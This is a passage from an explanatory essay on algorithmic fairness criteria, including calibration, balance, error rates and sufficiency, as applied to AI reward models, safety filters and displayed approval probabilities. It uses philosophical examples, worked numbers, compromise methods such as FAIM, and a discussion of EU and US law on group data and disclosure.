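| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average score when the coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score when it lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |

The scores are calibrated in both rooms but violate the ten other criteria that Hedden considers, including both balance conditions, equal error rates and independence. Since nobody in the example is treated unfairly, Hedden concludes that none of those ten is necessary for fairness. Unequal base rates can't explain the violations, because half the coins in each room land heads.

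Groups of annotators are like the groups in Hedden's coin example when they compare responses in random order and one group's choices are harder to predict. If Hedden is right, a balance gap between such groups doesn't by itself show that the reward model is unfair to anyone. But the coins are correctly labeled, whereas a reward model has to estimate its probabilities and may have had less data for one group. Hedden allows that a violation can be evidence of some other unfairness.

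*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes a reply by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi. According to Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, they object that a coin's label describes that coin, while real algorithms judge one person from data about others. Fleisher answers with a modified example in which people label each coin based on the past behaviour of other coins from the same factory run. The example still seems fair, even though the scores are now inferred from other cases.

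The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by the philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone that is more useful for reward models. In their view, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and that accuracy could be improved without unreasonably compromising its predictions for others. This distinguishes a group that no model can predict well because its members disagree with each other from a group whose choices the developer could have predicted better with more data.

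### Whether calibration is necessary

Hedden's example doesn't rule out calibration, but Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration doesn't give scores the same meaning for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups. Suppose that among people with a score of 0.7, 70% of men and 70% of women approve of a response, but 90% of younger women and 50% of older women do. For an older woman, calibration by sex doesn't settle whether the score means 70% or 50%. Hu adds that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, because any other predictor is miscalibrated for the group of people it gets wrong.

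Nobody could identify that last group in advance, so the objection isn't a practical one. Developers can check the groups they can identify, as multicalibration does for overlapping groups. Hu's main point still applies to any shorter list of groups. A reward model that passes a test by sex may be badly calibrated by age, and somebody has to decide which tests to run.

Fleisher offers direct counterexamples. In one, a city must decide which houses need lead removal. Missing a house could poison children and removal is cheap, so the city gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners more often have lead paint, so the same score corresponds to different rates of lead in the two groups, which violates sufficiency. Yet nobody has a reasonable complaint. In another, a college deliberately scores Black applicants more generously to redress past injustice.

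In both examples, the so-called score already includes a decision. The city could instead keep accurate probabilities and treat every house above a very low cut-off. The college could keep accurate predictions of who will graduate and use different cut-offs. The counterexamples therefore show that decisions can violate sufficiency and still be fair, but they are weaker evidence that a fair institution needs miscalibrated predictions.

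Hedden also considers a case in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. A score can then be calibrated only by using the room, so calibration conflicts with a fairness rule that forbids the algorithm from using group membership. Hedden would be inclined to give up the rule. The same conflict arises for a group-blind reward model when annotator groups judge the same responses and approve at different rates.

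### Who acts on the score

In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) argue that the answer depends on how people use the score. They treat unfairness as wrongful discrimination. Roughly, a practice discriminates if it treats people worse because they belong to a socially salient group, and either leaves that group worse off than others or stems from hostility or contempt.

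In the first example, Ann and Bob use a film recommender that scores each film by the probability that they will enjoy it. Watching a film is worth 1 if they enjoy it and −1 if they dislike it, and not watching is worth 0. If the true probability is p, watching has an expected value of 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above 0.5. The best rule is therefore to watch only films with p above 0.5, and if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this earns an average of 0.25 per film scored. Ann's scores equal the true probabilities, so she gets this average. If Bob's scores are 0.2 too high, he watches every film with a true probability above 0.3, and his average falls to 0.21. If the recommender overestimates scores in this way for men generally, it discriminates against them.

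Equal error rates would not protect Bob. Men and women might watch the same number of films they should have skipped, but the films men watched by mistake might each have had a 10% chance of pleasing them, and the films women watched by mistake a 40% chance. Each mistake would then leave a man worse off by 0.8 on average and a woman by 0.2.

In the second example, a judge decides whether to release prisoners, and the only harm that counts is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. The judge uses different cut-offs for men and women to make the error rates equal, so men and women who would not reoffend face the same expected harm. The judge's high-or-low risk rating can't satisfy sufficiency when base rates differ, but Loi and Heitz see no discrimination in that.

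However, the judge can start from a calibrated score and fail sufficiency only in the rating derived from it, so the example is compatible with using a calibrated score and a separate rule for decisions. Whether the harm is equal also depends on whom one averages over. Suppose 60% of the men and 80% of the women would not reoffend, and the judge wrongly holds 20% of these people in each group. The judge then wrongly holds 12% of all the men and 16% of all the women. Loi and Heitz acknowledge this and note that equalizing harm over all prisoners in each group would require different error rates.

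### Criteria as costs

A result by Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, connects sufficiency with the costs of mistakes. Let a false positive cost c and a false negative cost 1 − c. For a case with probability q of being positive, the expected costs are

flag it: c · (1 − q)

don't flag it: (1 − c) · q

Flagging has no higher expected loss than not flagging when q ≥ c, so the best cut-off is c. A cut-off of 0.5 is right if the two mistakes are equally bad, and a cut-off of 0.2 is right if a missed positive is four times as bad as a false alarm.

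Laidlaw and Russell say that a decision rule satisfies sufficiency if it applies a single cut-off to some score that satisfies sufficiency. If the costs are the same for every group, the best rule does this by applying one cut-off to the true probability. If c differs between groups, so do the cut-offs. For example, if c is 0.2 for group A and 0.5 for group B, the rule flags a case with a probability of 0.3 only in group A. According to their lemma, the rule then violates sufficiency, provided some cases fall between the two cut-offs. If none do, the difference in costs changes no decisions.

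The second half of the lemma has exceptions. Suppose half of the flagged cases in group A have a probability of 0.3 and half have 0.9, while all those in group B have 0.6. Flagged cases then average 0.6 in both groups. Suppose also that unflagged cases average 0.1 in both groups, but some in group B are at 0.3. The flag itself is then a score that satisfies sufficiency, even though the rule flags cases at 0.3 in group A and not in group B. Such coincidences should be rare, but they show that a flag can be equally reliable in two groups while the rule applies different standards to them.

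A developer who chooses a fairness criterion may therefore be deciding, without saying so, how bad each kind of error is. In the earlier example, FairCrowd, which combines annotators' labels under demographic parity, used cut-offs of 0.6 for comments about a minority and 0.4 for other comments. Read this way, the cut-offs imply that wrongly calling a comment toxic is 1.5 times as bad as missing a toxic one when the comment is about the minority, but only two thirds as bad for other comments. A developer who would not defend those ratios has a reason to doubt the parity constraint.

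Assuming that errors harm every group equally isn't always right either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Long argues that fairness requires giving the harm from errors equal weight for each group. If an error harms one group more, the cut-offs should differ. For example, bail set too high may be a heavier burden on poor people.

An auditor can sometimes infer how a moderator weighs wrongly blocking a comment against wrongly publishing one by finding c, the probability of harm at which the moderator switches from publishing to blocking. By Laidlaw and Russell's bound, 74 decisions per group are enough to locate c within 0.05 with 95% confidence if the true probabilities are spread evenly. The method needs uncertain cases, since everyone blocks a comment that is certainly harmful. Its simplest form also assumes that the auditor knows each case's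 true probability and that the moderator minimizes expected loss.

### Three uses of a reward score

| Use | What matters | What is idle | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking signal in training | Fit to each group's choices | Equal average rewards for different prompts; error rates at a cut-off | Some group's preferred response on disputed items |
| Cut-off in a safety filter | Error rates, and sufficiency at the cut-off | Exact scores far from the cut-off | Equal error rates or a single standard of risk |
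| Probability shown to people | Calibration within groups | Balance, separation and independence | Equal error rates, and often a group-blind score |

When a reward model is used to rank responses, equal average rewards across groups' prompts benefit no group, because only comparisons between responses to the same prompt matter. Each group's excess error is the useful measure. Calibration matters in reinforcement learning, which uses the size of the reward differences, but not in best-of-N sampling, which uses only their order.

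The problem is manageable for the judge, who can receive a calibrated score and apply a separate standard to it. Training also removes this safeguard, because the policy is trained directly on the reward. The weights on annotator groups and the KL penalty serve the same function as the judge's cut-offs, and no fairness criterion determines them.

A safety filter is closest to the older setting. Suppose it receives 1,000 responses in each of two dialects and correctly estimates how likely each response is to be harmful.

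| Probability of harm | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 300 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 700 |

With one cut-off at 0.5, the filter blocks 40 of the 670 harmless responses in dialect A (6.0%) and 20 of the 770 in dialect B (2.6%). Loi, Herlitz and Heidari hold that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same prospects of benefit or harm. If harmlessness is what justifies publication, then by this principle all harmless responses should have the same chance of being published, and speakers of dialect A have grounds for complaint.

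To bring dialect A's rate down to 2.6%, the filter would have to release 113 of its 200 blocked responses, about 90 of them harmful. To bring dialect B's rate up to 6.0%, it would have to block about 43 more responses, 26 of them harmless, which would help nobody who speaks dialect A. Fleisher reports that Long and others object to equal error rates because a system can reach them this way, by making someone worse off. For COMPAS, Pleiss and colleagues advise improving the predictions instead, and their advice applies here too.

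Exact scores far from the cut-off don't affect what the filter blocks. It would block the same responses if it scored the most dangerous ones 0.95 instead of 0.8. Independence becomes relevant if the harm labels are suspect, as when annotators mistake dialect for aggression. The designer should then fix the labels, because a filter that relies on bad labels can still block the wrong responses even if it blocks each group's responses at the same rate.

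The third use resembles the film recommender. Suppose an app shows users how likely they are to approve of a response, using the group-blind score from the earlier table. Group A approves of 90% of the responses that score 0.8 and 30% of those that score 0.2, while group B approves of 70% and 10%. With Loi and Heitz's values, a user who reads everything that scores above 0.5 makes the same choices as with correct probabilities, so the miscalibration does no harm. Loi and Heitz also consider people whose alternative is worth 0.5, who should read a response only if their chance of approving is above 75%. Among these people, members of group A still lose nothing, but members of group B will read the responses that score 0.8, which are worth only 0.4 to them, and lose 0.1 each time.

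Equalizing the groups' average scores would not help here, since it could make correct probabilities wrong. If the user's group is known, the designer can show each group its own probability. Otherwise, the designer can still specify whose approval is being reported, for instance with "80% of our annotators liked this". That is accurate, but users have to guess how typical they are.

*On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) identifies a limit that all three analyses share. The usual criteria count only a decision's immediate effects on the people it directly concerns. They leave out the authors in the peer-review example and anyone whom a released harmful response later hurts.

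### Compromises

One way to avoid choosing is to satisfy each criterion partly. *Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) proposes the Fair Interpolation Method (FAIM) for this. FAIM computes three adjusted versions of the scores, one for calibration within groups and one for each of the two balance conditions, then mixes them using weights the developer chooses. The mixing uses optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible.

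One test of FAIM used synthetic credit data in which the original scores overrated one group and underrated another. The false positive rate was 87% for the overrated group and 0% for the underrated group, and the false negative rates were 0.2% and 99%. With equal weights on the three criteria, the false positive rates became 56% and 6%, still 50 points apart, and the false negative rates became 3% and 45%. Accuracy rose from 85% to 88%. Calibration alone gave almost the same false positive rates, 56% and 3%, so much of the gain came from correcting bad scores.

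On the COMPAS data, FAIM changed the risk class only of some people with the middle score of 5. Zehlike and colleagues recommend abandoning the COMPAS model, because they see no point in making random guessing fair.

If a case has a calibrated score of 0.8 and a balanced score of 0.6, mixing them into a score of 0.7 gives neither the probability of a positive label nor a guarantee of equal averages. That may be acceptable in a filter, but not when the score is shown to people as a probability. FAIM also adjusts each group's scores differently, so the system needs each case's group as an input when it is in use.

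According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, compares matched people who differ only in group membership and asks whether sufficiency and equalized odds can both hold among them. The tests that give a reward model the same text in two dialects follow a similar idea. Critics reply that one can't isolate race or sex from the traits that go with it.

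*Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) recommends a simpler approach, in which developers set tolerances in advance for how far each metric may differ between groups. This standard is easy to check, but the permitted gaps can all disadvantage the same group. In the earlier example with base rates of 0.4 and 0.3, the groups were within five points of each other on every measure, yet the first group had both the higher false positive rate (17% against 15%) and the higher false negative rate (32.5% against 27.5%). Tight tolerances are also hard to check for small groups. With 140 comparisons, a group's accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points, which is too large to verify a 2-point tolerance.

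Dai and Xiao also argue for keeping several metrics even when they are inconsistent. They say that different metrics express different people's ideas of fairness, so dropping one excludes the people who hold that idea. They add that optimizing conflicting objectives together prevents a model from exploiting the flaws of any single metric. Their evidence for this last claim comes largely from other kinds of objectives, such as image tasks that share a network, so it may not apply to fairness metrics for reward models.

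One objection is that conflicting metrics will confuse users and regulators. One reply is that regulators can set an acceptable range for each metric. A more serious problem is that a developer with many metrics can publicize whichever looks best. For example, Northpointe and ProPublica each had a true statistic in their favour. Naming the main metric before the audit would limit such selective reporting.

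On Fleisher's account, the remaining metrics are still useful because a violation is evidence of unfairness. The strength of that evidence depends on what else people know about the system. If a reward model is less accurate for one dialect, for instance, an auditor can check whether the translations read naturally and whether annotators split evenly on near-ties. However, this approach sets no fixed standard, and developers who interpret the evidence themselves may be lenient.

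### Law, authority and disclosure

Zehlike and colleagues point out that the law generally forbids discrimination without favouring one metric, and that courts often balance conflicting rights. The law does restrict the data and methods that developers can use. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data that reveal religion, ethnic origin or political opinions, among other traits, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Article 9 does not list sex or age. Developers can ask paid annotators for consent in a survey, but users are harder because developers would have to request or infer their religion.

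Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added an exception that allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not suffice. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so a reward model for a general chatbot would not automatically qualify. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems.

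Some uses of group data are illegal even if the data were collected lawfully. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If an employer used a reward model to grade applicants' answers, group-specific cut-offs could be illegal even if they equalized error rates. The law does not cover a chatbot that adapts the length of its summaries.

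Within these limits, someone still has to choose the groups and weights. Card and Smith say that advocating a particular notion of value is fundamentally a political act, and they recommend seeking out a broad range of perspectives. Consultation may not produce agreement, though. In one study that Dai and Xiao cite, child-welfare workers who helped define fairness criteria held substantially different ideas of fairness. A single choice of weights can also have a large effect, as in Gupta and colleagues' toxicity model, which gave all the weight to annotators from the group a post was about.

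People affected by these choices can contest them only if they know about them. Dai and Xiao propose a "Metric Provenance Sheet" that states what each metric measures, its limitations, and whose values it reflects or omits. For a reward model, such a sheet could also list the number of labels from each group, the weights, and any cut-offs, along with how serious each cut-off treats one kind of error as being relative to the other. "We treat a missed threat as four times as bad as a wrongly blocked joke" is easier to dispute than "the cut-off is 0.2".

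Existing law requires less than this. Under Article 53 and Annex XI of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, most providers of general-purpose models must document their key design choices, what the model is designed to optimize for, and how they looked for identifiable biases in the data. They must give this documentation to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it.
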